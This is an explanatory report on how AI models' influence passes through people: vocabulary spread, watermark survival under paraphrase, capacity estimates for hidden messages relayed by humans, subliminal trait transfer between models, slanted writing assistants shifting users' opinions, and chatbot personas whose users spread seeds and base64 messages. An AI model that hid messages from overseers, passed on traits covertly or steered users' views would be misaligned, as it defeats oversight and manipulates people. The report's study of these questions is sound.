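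Changes in transcription software can look like changes in speech. YouTube's automatic transcripts contain an unexplained jump in "um" from about May 2020, probably because the software changed. Yakura and colleagues avoided this problem by transcribing every recording with the same program. They found a similar rise in "delve" in 360,445 academic talks, though many of the speakers had prepared their words.

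None of the podcast comparisons can distinguish a speaker who learned "delve" from ChatGPT from one who learned it from a colleague. Both would count as an effect of ChatGPT's release. Yakura and colleagues also simulated a social network in which a single, widely heard source changed the vocabulary of people who had no contact with it. The simulation shows that such spread is possible but doesn't measure how much of it occurred.

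An experiment with 496 people tested the direct route. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything about its vocabulary.

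Random assignment rules out scripts, earlier trends and copying from other people, so this is strong evidence that a chatbot can change which words someone uses minutes later. It is much weaker evidence about lasting habits, because the participants already knew both words and had just played a game in which using the same names for things helped. The podcasts show a change over months, but that change can't be traced to individual conversations with a chatbot. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that people absorb some AI vocabulary, although how much they absorb outside science and technology podcasts is uncertain.

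### When a word becomes notorious

In March and April 2024, researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT overused, and "delve" soon became a popular joke. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) examined abstracts of about 1.3 million papers on the preprint server arXiv. It found that use of "delve" and "intricate" began to decline almost immediately after the lists appeared, while use of "significant", which is too ordinary to arouse suspicion, continued to rise.

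*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives yearly figures for abstracts in journals from MDPI, a large open-access publisher. The table shows the share of abstracts that contain each word.

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| pivotal | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| crucial | 3.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
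| underscores | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| enhance | 3.1% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| robust | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.1% |

Use of the best-known AI words may have declined because authors began to avoid them or because chatbots stopped producing them. Geng and Trotta favour avoidance because the decline began before May 2024, when GPT-4o, the model that others had blamed for it, came out.

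But OpenAI's models were already using "delve" less before that. When Yakura and colleagues had successive models revise arXiv abstracts, the odds of finding "delve" in the revised version were about 380 times the human level for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 40 times for GPT-4o, but 0.7 times for GPT-5. *Beyond Via* (2026) also finds that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Model changes therefore probably explain much of the later decline of these words in writing. They could also explain why "crucial" fell while "enhance" kept rising, even though Geng and Trotta had named both words in the same 2024 paper.

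Speech provides better evidence that people are avoiding "delve". If chatbots had only stopped using the word, people's use of it should have returned to its earlier level. Instead, its use in the sample across all podcast categories fell 35% below the expected level, with a wide confidence interval (7% to 57%). GPT-5's slight tendency not to use "delve" is unlikely to be the reason, because other words that ChatGPT tends not to use did not become less common in speech.

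There is also direct evidence that writers remove such words, as Baumler and colleagues' participants did with "dive" and "endeavor". In research that Liang and colleagues cite, peer reviewers took "delve" as a sign that an author was not a native English speaker, and authors who expected this reaction tried to remove signs of ChatGPT from their papers. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) suggests that authors are more likely to keep "underscore" because it sounds natural in a scientific paper.

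Avoiding a few words makes little difference to the overall trace of AI vocabulary. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked 20 AI-favoured words in arXiv papers. In 2025, they made up 0.548% of the words in abstracts, up from 0.240% in 2015. Their share in the body of the papers also more than doubled.

How long a trace lasts depends on the word. In podcasts, "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and had fallen below its expected level by early 2026, so its use was elevated for about three years at most. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, were still above their expected levels then.

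A word that people adopt permanently becomes weaker evidence of AI use, because it also becomes common in text written without a chatbot. This may soon be true of marker words in biomedical papers. Before ChatGPT, at least one of Holzwarth and colleagues' marker words appeared in 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 79% of those from elsewhere. By 2025, the figures were 96% and 95%.

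## Whether a hidden message could survive a human relay

The 14 students left enough of the watermark in their rewrites for a detector to find it after about 800 tokens, so people can pass on a statistical pattern that they cannot see. It is harder to say whether a model could use such a pattern to send a hidden message through people. That depends on whether anyone can still detect the signature, whether a receiver can still read a payload of several bits, and whether anything that receives the message would act on it.

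The answers can differ for the same text. The students' watermark stayed detectable, but it carried no information beyond its own presence and did not affect how a reader would understand the text.

### What a hidden channel needs

A hidden channel needs a sender that can encode a message in its wording, a receiver that has the same key or the same habits, and enough text to make up for the editing. A watermark meets these conditions for the provider, whose software steers the word choices and whose detector has the key. The model can't use the watermark to send its own messages, because it doesn't have the key or control how its words are sampled. It would instead have to plan its wording around a code that the receiver also knew. Models have shown a limited ability to hide messages in text.

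The simplest message is a single prearranged signal, where a pattern's presence means "yes" and its absence means "no". Reading it is the same task as detecting a watermark, so it would survive as much rewriting as a watermark of equal strength. Longer messages are more fragile because the receiver must also work out which of many possible patterns the sender used.

### How much could get through

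Information theory sets an upper limit on the payload. Suppose a text contains 200 open word choices and the sender uses each to send one bit, with "overcast" standing for 0, say, and "grey" for 1. Unedited, the text carries 200 bits. A person then overwrites half of the choices at random. An overwritten choice still matches the original bit half of the time by luck, so the receiver reads 75% of the bits correctly. If a share p of the bits is wrong, the most information that any code can deliver per choice is

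C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.25, this is about 0.19 bits, or 38 bits over the whole text. The loss is so large because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong. If the relay had marked the choices it overwrote, the receiver could ignore them and still read 100 bits.

The table extends the calculation to other amounts of editing. The last column gives the z-score for a checker who already knows the pattern and only tests whether the text contains it.

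| Choices overwritten | Bits read wrongly | Limit per choice | Limit for 200 choices | z-score for detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.71 bits | 143 bits | 12.7 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.46 bits | 91 bits | 10.6 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.19 bits | 38 bits | 7.1 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.03 bits | 6 bits | 2.8 |
| 90% | 45% | 0.007 bits | 1.4 bits | 1.4 |

When little of the signal survives, a text can carry a hidden message of at most roughly 0.72 × z² bits. For a text that just reaches the usual detection threshold of z = 4, that is about 12 bits. A single answer rewritten by one of the 14 students, with an average z of about 2.4, can carry up to about four bits, enough to pick one of 16 prearranged messages. The retelling from memory that repeated ten green tokens had a z of 1, so it can carry less than one bit.

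Only very long messages come close to these limits. With 200 choices, chance can produce enough errors to spoil the message, so the sender has to allow for this by sending fewer bits. If half of the choices are overwritten and the receiver can misread the message at most 1% of the time, a standard approximation for short messages gives a payload of about 19 bits instead of the limit of 38. If four fifths are overwritten, the payload is almost zero by the same approximation.

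Real edits usually leave even less, because the receiver also loses track of which word belongs to which bit. Suppose the code assigns bits to words by position. When an editor changes "postponed" to "put off", every later word moves one place, so the receiver compares those words with the wrong bits and they match only by chance. A sender can avoid this by tying each bit to the neighbouring words, as most watermarks do, but then one edit damages several bits.

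In a 400-token text with 200 open choices, replacing a quarter of the tokens could overwrite half of the choices, because editors mostly change words that have alternatives. If the edits are clustered, as when someone rewrites two paragraphs and leaves the rest alone, the receiver may recognise the damaged part and ignore it, which brings the limit closer to the 100 bits of the marked-up text.

A sender could also repeat the same message in many texts, and the limits would then add up. But the receiver would need to know which texts to combine, since every unrelated text adds noise.

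### Measured payloads after paraphrase

Tests show that watermarks carrying a message are less reliable once the text has been edited. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, trained two small models to paraphrase in slightly different ways. One writes the sentences that stand for 0 and the other writes those that stand for 1. A trained classifier then recovers the bits. Using whole sentences keeps the bits aligned when someone adds or deletes a word, because the number of sentences stays the same.

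Passages of 128 tokens carried 5.6 bits on average, or one bit per 23 tokens. The table shows how many bits the classifier read correctly after different kinds of rewriting. For a second version, Xu and colleagues trained the classifier on altered text. The limits come from applying the formula above to 5.6 bits per passage.

| Rewriting | Bits correct | Limit per passage | Bits correct, trained on altered text | Limit per passage |
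|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 4.1 bits | – | – |
| Into Spanish and back | 82.1% | 1.8 bits | 90.0% | 3.0 bits |
| Paraphrase by Pegasus | 73.9% | 1.0 bits | 86.5% | 2.4 bits |
| Paraphrase by Llama-2-7B | 71.4% | 0.8 bits | 84.9% | 2.2 bits |

If bit errors are independent, the classifier would read every bit correctly in about 78% of unedited passages but in 15% of those paraphrased by Llama-2-7B. Two older watermarks that Xu and colleagues adapted to carry a payload, one of them the green list, did worse, with bit accuracy of 61–64% before paraphrase and no better than guessing afterwards.

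In the same experiment, training on altered text made the payload easier to read after the Llama paraphrase but the signature harder to detect. Bit accuracy rose from 71.4% to 84.9%, while the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 43.9% to 36.8%. Reading the bits only requires telling the two kinds of marked sentence apart, but detection also depends on how often unmarked text resembles the code.

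Error-correcting codes can make up for wrong bits by using more text. The simplest method is to send each bit several times and take a majority vote. If each copy is read correctly 71.4% of the time, sending 15 copies would raise the accuracy to 96%, but each bit of the message would then take about 345 tokens. Better codes spread the message over the whole text and need less of it, but even a perfect code would need about 170 tokens per bit, or at least 4,000 tokens for a 24-bit payload like the one in the ArcMark test. ArcMark needed less text because most of its sentences came through the test unchanged. The pseudorandom codes covered by the theory of editing can hide this redundancy, but their guarantees apply only to limited edits, and a retelling changes far more.

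Xu and colleagues also point out a basic limit of marking text by paraphrasing it. The marked and original versions have the same meaning, so a second paraphrase could happen to restore the original and remove the mark entirely.

Their sender and receiver trained together, so they were unusually well matched. When Xu and colleagues gave a GPT model ten examples of each kind of sentence and asked it to classify new ones, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A receiver that had to work out the code from a few examples would recover almost none of the message, even from unedited text.

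### Watermarks that pass into other models

Signatures can also have an effect without anyone reading them, because developers train new models on text that older models wrote. A model trained on enough watermarked text can pick up the watermark's bias toward certain tokens after certain others. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in the new model.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had Llama-2 write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then trained a Llama-1 model on varying shares of watermarked pairs. They gave the trained model other watermarked text and recorded which token it predicted at each of 225,000 positions. When 5% of the training text was watermarked, the model predicted the watermark's green tokens so often that chance would produce such a result less than once in 100,000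 times. When they could read only the model's written answers, they needed at least 10% watermarked text for equally strong evidence.

The watermark was much easier to detect when its context window was short. In a test on 30,000 tokens of output, the average p-value, the probability of so strong a result by chance, was around 10⁻⁴⁴ for a window of one token, 10⁻¹⁰ for two and 0.04 for four. Short sequences recur often in the training text, so the model has many opportunities to learn which token tends to follow them. Most five-token sequences (a four-token window plus the next token) appear too rarely for the model to learn the pattern.

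In the TextSeal paper, Sander and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. They trained a student model with 3 billion parameters on about 2,400 worked maths solutions written by a teacher model with 14 billion. They detected TextSeal's watermark in the student's predictions with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, and watermarks using the Gumbel method and SynthID-Text also transferred. This test was more favourable to the detector because it used the same solutions the student had trained on. The researchers had filtered these solutions for correctness and format but kept the teacher's exact words.

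Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, did paraphrase the text before training a model on it. They used DIPPER to paraphrase 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs from a 9-billion-parameter GLM model, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the result. They tested new text from the Llama model for the GLM model's watermark. The table gives median p-values, where lower values are stronger evidence of the watermark.

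| Watermark | Context window | Tokens tested | Student trained on original text | Student trained on paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | None | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Green list | 1 token | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list | 2 tokens | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text | None | 3,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 |
| SynthID-Text | 1 token | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.02 |
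| SynthID-Text | 2 tokens | 1 million | 0.58 | 1.0 |

Paraphrase removed most of the inherited signal but sometimes left enough to detect. The first two p-values rose by more than 70 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to a drop in the z-score from about 19 to between 4 and 5, so roughly a quarter of the signal remained. The 14 students' rewrites kept a similar share of the watermark, so a model trained on enough human paraphrases of text with a strong, short-window watermark might also retain a trace of it.

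Such inheritance is much less likely with Google's deployed SynthID-Text because it uses a four-token window. The TextSeal experiment detected SynthID-Text in a student model at a window of three, but it did so by testing the student's predictions on the student's own training texts. Pan and colleagues looked for the watermark in new writing and found no sign of it at a window of two, even without paraphrase.

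A watermark's owner can learn something about how a developer trained a model by detecting the inherited watermark in it. The watermark is not an instruction, and it has little effect on what the new model does. In the 2024 experiments by Sander and colleagues, student models trained on watermarked and unwatermarked text scored about the same on most tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Radioactivity is therefore good evidence that a signature can reach another model, but not that the model would act on it.

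### Traits carried by unrelated data

Subliminal learning is closer to a real effect. A student model trained on another model's output can take on one of that model's traits, even if the output seems unrelated to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that referred to the trait and trained a copy of the same model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. They also found that a student could acquire broadly harmful behaviour from a harmful teacher's number sequences.

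Here the receiver needs no key. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) summarises one possible explanation, which is that a model's training happens to link certain tokens to a concept such as owls. Copies of the model share these links, so training a copy on the linked tokens also strengthens the concept. This would explain why the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same base model. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared.

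Researchers have since reproduced subliminal learning in other settings. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports an effect in all eight of its new training tasks. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) examines chains of models in which each student becomes the next teacher, and finds that a trait fades slowly if it reaches the first student at all.

The size of the effect varies a lot. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Training on a biased teacher's number sequences raised the probability of naming the favoured animal by three percentage points on average. That figure averages over the whole course of training, so it isn't directly comparable with the 48 points for owls. Some traits didn't transfer at all, and attempts to transmit harmful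 behaviour gave no reliable result.

The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Another group also found the effect only with this method but regards the method as part of the mechanism. If either is right, a model would be less likely to pick up traits this way during its initial training on web text, which adjusts all of its parameters. The experiments on GPT models can't settle this, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

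### Paraphrase before training

Several studies have combined subliminal learning with paraphrase, but they reworded different things, and only some of the results bear on a relay.

In two of these experiments, the researchers changed the prompts but not the teacher's answers. According to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found weaker transfer when the student's prompts were worded differently from the teacher's. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that the trait still passed to the student in many cases after they reworded the prompts. These experiments show how much the surrounding context matters, but a person who relays an answer changes the answer itself.

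Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 neutral sentences on subjects such as how microscopes work. A second model discarded any paraphrase that departed from the original meaning. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases preferred dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases by a neutral model. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and only two to three points for elephants and wolves. For owls, the difference could have been due to chance.

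Even after training on a dolphin-loving model's faithful paraphrases of insults to dolphins, the student preferred dolphins 18.1 points more often. This is good evidence that wording alone can carry a trait between two copies of a model, since the meaning was fixed and hostile to the trait. It doesn't show that a trait survives rewriting, because no one reworded the biased model's text afterwards. If anything, it suggests that the trait depends on the last writer's wording, which in a human relay is a person's.

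Draganov and colleagues come closest to testing a relay. Gemma-3, a Google model with a favourable attitude to one of four subjects, answered a large set of general questions. Filters removed references to the subject, and an OpenAI model then paraphrased every answer. The researchers trained other models on the paraphrased answers and asked each one 50 questions about its favourites. The table shows how often these models named the subject. Models trained on a neutral model's answers hardly ever named it.

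| Subject | GPT-4.1, original answers | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, original answers | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Paraphrase weakened the transfer in seven of the eight cases but did not stop it. The average fell from 57% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% for GPT-4.1 mini. The one increase, of eight answers out of 50, could easily be chance.

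The trait also passed between models from different developers, which rarely happens in ordinary subliminal learning. Draganov and colleagues suggest that many models learn the same associations between a subject and subtle features of wording and framing. Some of the signal may therefore lie in what the answers say. Many answers were only a few words long, so a paraphrase could change little. In one pro-British example, a paraphrased list of forgotten party tasks changed "bin liners" to "trash bags" but kept the same three items. A signal in the choice of items would survive any faithful rewording, but it would be closer to influence through meaning than to a hidden signature.

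These conditions also favoured transfer, because every answer in the training data came from the biased teacher. In a separate test, the effect depended on the share of such answers in the data, not their number, so mixing in ordinary text would dilute it.

### What a person in the middle would change

Models did all of the rewriting in these experiments, and people would change the text in ways that could weaken or preserve a trait.

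Rewording probably damages a hidden message the most. People bring writing habits that come from neither model and, judging by the editing experiments, remove more of a stylistic trace than a second model does. They also change the context, for example by putting an answer to a question into an email or a web page. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* cites a finding that subliminal learning requires some shared context between the prompts used in training and those used in testing. People also leave out some answers entirely.

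A large number of texts could offset some of this. Different people make different changes, which partly cancel out over thousands of texts, whereas a single model's bias always points in the same direction. A trace too faint to detect in any one rewrite could still affect a model trained on all of them. This is how Pan and colleagues could find a watermark in a student model whose training texts had all been through a paraphraser.

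But the relayed text would also have to make up a reasonable share of the training data. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI has helped with a majority of recent biomedical abstracts, so text with some AI in it is common. Much less of it comes from any one model, and a watermark or a subliminal trait depends on the particular model. Traces from models with different keys would mostly act as noise for one another.

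An experiment on subliminal learning with human rewriters looks feasible. People would paraphrase sentences written by a biased and a neutral copy of the same model, without knowing which copy wrote which, and two more copies would train on the results. Gisler and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 single sentences. At a minute per sentence, paraphrasing two sets of that size would take about 330 hours. A test of watermark inheritance would take much longer. Pan and colleagues used 200,000 answers, and rewriting that many at the students' pace of ten minutes per answer would take more than 33,000 hours.

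## How people carry a model's influence without its wording

A paraphrase is meant to keep a text's meaning, so it also keeps whatever in that meaning could change a reader's mind. Someone who repeats a model's argument in their own words still passes on its claims, choice of facts, emphasis and framing. Watermarks and most stylistic traces depend on the wording, so paraphrasing can remove them while leaving the argument intact.

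### The same argument in new words

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot about a planned tram and gets this answer: "Although the new tram line will be expensive, towns that built one saw shops reopen and streets become quieter." The resident later tells a neighbour: "Yeah, it costs a fortune. But look at places with light rail: local business came back, traffic noise dropped."

The resident's version shares no words with the chatbot's, so the watermark is gone, and the slang is the resident's own. But the neighbour has heard the same claims about cost, shops and noise. Both versions cite only towns where the tram worked, leaving out any where few people used it. Both admit the cost as an objection and then answer it, and both emphasise the benefits by ending on two of them.

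A person can also keep most of a chatbot's wording but reverse its argument, as in "Although towns that built a tram line saw shops reopen and streets become quieter, the new one will be expensive." This sentence argues against the tram, but it uses every word of the chatbot's answer and adds only "a". It also keeps 12 of the original's 18 pairs of neighbouring words, so much of a watermark with a short context window would survive.

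The neighbour also can't tell whether the argument came from a chatbot, a newspaper or a council leaflet. A model's choice of content can help a classifier identify the model, as in Sun and colleagues' test on summaries, but one remark about a tram contains far too little information for that.

### Assistants that take sides

The clearest evidence that a model's slant can reach people comes from experiments with writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggested text from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word. For one group, the researchers secretly instructed the model to argue that social media is good for society, and for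 the other, that it is bad. A separate panel of 500 people judged which side each sentence of the replies took.

People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side. That figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably an odds ratio. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, rather than doubling to 56%.

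Laziness explains only part of this. Assisted participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to +1 (good), the assistant shifted the fastest writers' posts by 0.38, and it still shifted the posts of people who spent four to six minutes by 0.20.

The participants' stated views changed too. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The average shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation for each assistant, which is small for one person but could matter across millions of users.

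Few participants noticed the slant: 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed found its suggestions unbalanced. But the panel judged that 86% of a sample of the assistant's complete sentences took the intended side. A slant that is obvious in a large sample can be hard to see in the few suggestions one person gets, so an auditor would learn more by testing the assistant than by examining what its users publish.

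Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants at random, so the differences between groups are good evidence of cause and effect. They are weaker evidence of how far any individual moved, since nobody stated an opinion before writing. The survey also came straight after the task, and few people have entrenched views on the topic.

Members of the same research group later studied more divisive questions in a paper published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments on topics including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. People who saw a biased assistant's suggestions ended up almost half a point closer on a 1-to-5 scale to its position than people who didn't.

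The shift also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions. Their essays contained no text from the model, so no watermark detector could have linked the essays to it. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because these people chose to ignore the assistant. But people who reject every suggestion probably tend to disagree with them, which should have made a shift towards the assistant harder to find.

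Participants remained susceptible even when the researchers showed them a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, Science News reports. Such a notice gives people a reason to check facts, but every fact in a one-sided essay, or in the chatbot's answer about the tram, could be correct.

### Ideas that outlast the edit

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the influence gets into the text. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant, replaying each session on screen, and reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The interviewees said they read the suggestion and decided whether they agreed with it, instead of searching their memory for something to say.

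Participants often edited the suggestions they accepted, for example by replacing "however" with "but" or adding a story from their own lives, but they usually kept the central idea. One participant described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Another deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society", which softened the claim but kept the assistant's framing. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal to it, so the suggestion determined their topic without changing their opinion.

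Bhat and colleagues found a similar pattern in the session logs. They sorted the text into 20 topics. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it. Their odds of covering it in text they had typed themselves were still 1.65 times as high.

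Those ratios probably overstate the effect, because an assistant that continues a person's text will suggest bullying to someone already writing about it. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. The difference in topics between the groups is more convincing, because people were assigned to the assistants at random.

The typical assisted participant accepted 28 words in a post of 112. If those words had carried a green-list watermark as strong as the one in the earlier 400-token example, the whole post would have had a z-score of only 1.5, at about four tokens to three words. A model's influence can therefore be measurable across a group of participants even when any single post contains too little copied text to detect.

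### Writing that grows more alike

An assistant can steer its users even when nobody has given it an opinion. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and then to write an email asking for leave. About half received short suggestions from GPT-4o, which had not been instructed to favour any culture. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

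| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Writer's country correctly identified from any text | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Writer's country correctly identified from emails | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose sushi | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |

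The drop for emails suggests that the change went beyond the choice of food or festival. AI suggestions also moved Indian writing towards unassisted American writing more than they moved American writing the other way. In one pair of examples, a description of Diwali written without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while one written with AI mentioned "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

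Too few people changed their choice of food, festival or public figure to show much. The similarity result is also less certain than its tiny p-value suggests, because the test treated nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent although they came from 118 people. With suggestions switched on, about half of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans' came from the model, so some of the convergence must be the same model's words appearing in both groups.

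An older experiment supports that explanation, at least for wording. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), essays became more alike when people wrote them with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. But the phrases participants typed themselves followed much the same pattern with and without assistance. In the social media experiment, by contrast, the session logs show that the topics of self-typed text shifted. Both findings could be right if people keep their own phrasing but adopt a model's points, though the assistants also differed, as only one was instructed to argue a side.

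It may also matter who writes the first version. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) found that essays and stories on a given topic were less diverse when ChatGPT did the drafting than when people led the writing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most studies compare pure AI text with pure human text, so much of the research on convergence can't show what editing changes. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that essays can converge in their claims, themes and examples, and a paraphrase would leave that kind of sameness in place.

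### After the assistant has gone

If people keep habits of thought they picked up from a model, its influence can appear in text they write without it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) tested this with 61 college students. Some used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days and the others worked alone. On the seventh day, and again about a month later, everyone worked without ChatGPT.

The ChatGPT users were more creative while they had access and fell back to their starting level when they lost it, but their ideas remained more alike than before. The researchers pre-registered the experiment, committing to a plan in advance, but it had so few participants that it is only modest evidence of a lasting effect. The students may also have remembered particular ideas from the earlier sessions, which would be a narrower effect than a change in how they think.

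An AI can influence people's judgements without text. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* includes an experiment in which people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the trials in which the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. The paper reports that interacting with the biased AI increased people's own bias. Because there was no phrasing to copy, a shift like this could not carry a watermark or a stylistic trace.

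Neither the study by Agarwal and colleagues nor the 2023 social media experiment retested people days or weeks later, so the evidence for an immediate effect is much stronger than for a lasting one.

### From one person to the next

The co-writing experiments measured the effect on writers but not on potential readers of their posts. Psychologists use transmission chains to study how content changes as it passes from person to person. One person reads a text and retells it, the next sees only that retelling, and so on, while researchers track what is lost.

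*Lost Before Translation* (2026) applied this method to models, passing texts through 100 AI retellings and then having people read either the original or the final version. It concludes that a chain of models filters information, and that readers may miss the changes or even prefer them. But a chain of copies of one model can push a text in the same direction at every step, whereas each person in a human chain brings different interests.

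*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) passed stories through a chain of planning, writing, review and revision. In some chains, a human took over one stage and AI handled the rest. This design can show which stage benefits most from a human, but it is less useful for studying a relay, because every contributor had to make the story as creative as possible. Someone might remember a detail perfectly and still replace it with a better idea.

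Neither design measures what happens when a person hears a model's argument and repeats it. The wording should disappear long before the argument does. If each retelling kept 80% of the claims and 20% of the pairs of neighbouring words, to use invented rates, then after three retellings about half of the claims would remain but less than 1% of the word pairs. Real claims would not all be lost at the same rate. A qualification such as "although it will be expensive" might go first, which would make the case for the tram more one-sided with each retelling.

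### Users who spread a chatbot's persona

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Reddit users who spread a chatbot's messages with far more commitment. They came to believe that their chatbot had "awakened" as a persona with a continuing identity. They posted its manifestos about consciousness, recursion and spirals, founded online communities and campaigned for AI rights. In the comments, Lopez reports recording 115 cases and guesses that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands in total.

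Many of these users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", collections of information meant to revive a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a persona of the expected kind. Some of the manifestos were explicitly intended to get into the training data of future models.

People copy seeds exactly because seeds depend on their wording, so a watermark could survive the copying. The model influenced the users themselves through what they believed. A person who thinks a chatbot is a conscious being in trouble has a reason to post on its behalf, whether they use its words or their own.

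The personas' attempts at secret communication weren't very effective. Lopez asked several models to interpret a message made of emojis and symbols. Most of the readings shared loose themes, such as connection and freedom from restraint, but little else. In another case, two personas exchanged messages in base64, a standard encoding that looks like gibberish but anyone can decode. Their users apparently copied the text back and forth.

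### Explanations that need no intent

Lopez considers several interpretations, from personas that want friendship to an early attempt at takeover, and doesn't treat them as mutually exclusive. The main argument that an agent is involved is that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, which in most cases seemed to have arisen independently.

That convergence is weaker evidence than it looks because most of these people were using the same model, GPT-4o. Their conversations were not independent sources, since a habit from the model's training would show up in many of them. Commenters also pointed to earlier online writing about AI self-awareness that the model could have learned from.

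The timing fits a change in the product. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, but Lopez found almost no cases of this pattern before January 2025 and a sharp rise after an update in late March. Another update, in April, let ChatGPT remember earlier chats, which could have helped a persona persist from one conversation to the next. The cases subsided in August, when OpenAI temporarily withdrew the model.

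Users also contributed a great deal. In the few transcripts Lopez could find, users had often started with a seed from someone else, so they were asking for an awakening. Personas that opposed the talk of spirals seemed to be mirroring users who opposed it. One commenter argued that spreading the texts could be misguided altruism and that calling it parasitism ignored what the users believed. Lopez replied that the chatbots had also encouraged many users to feel overly important, and that a user's good motives don't make the relationship harmless.

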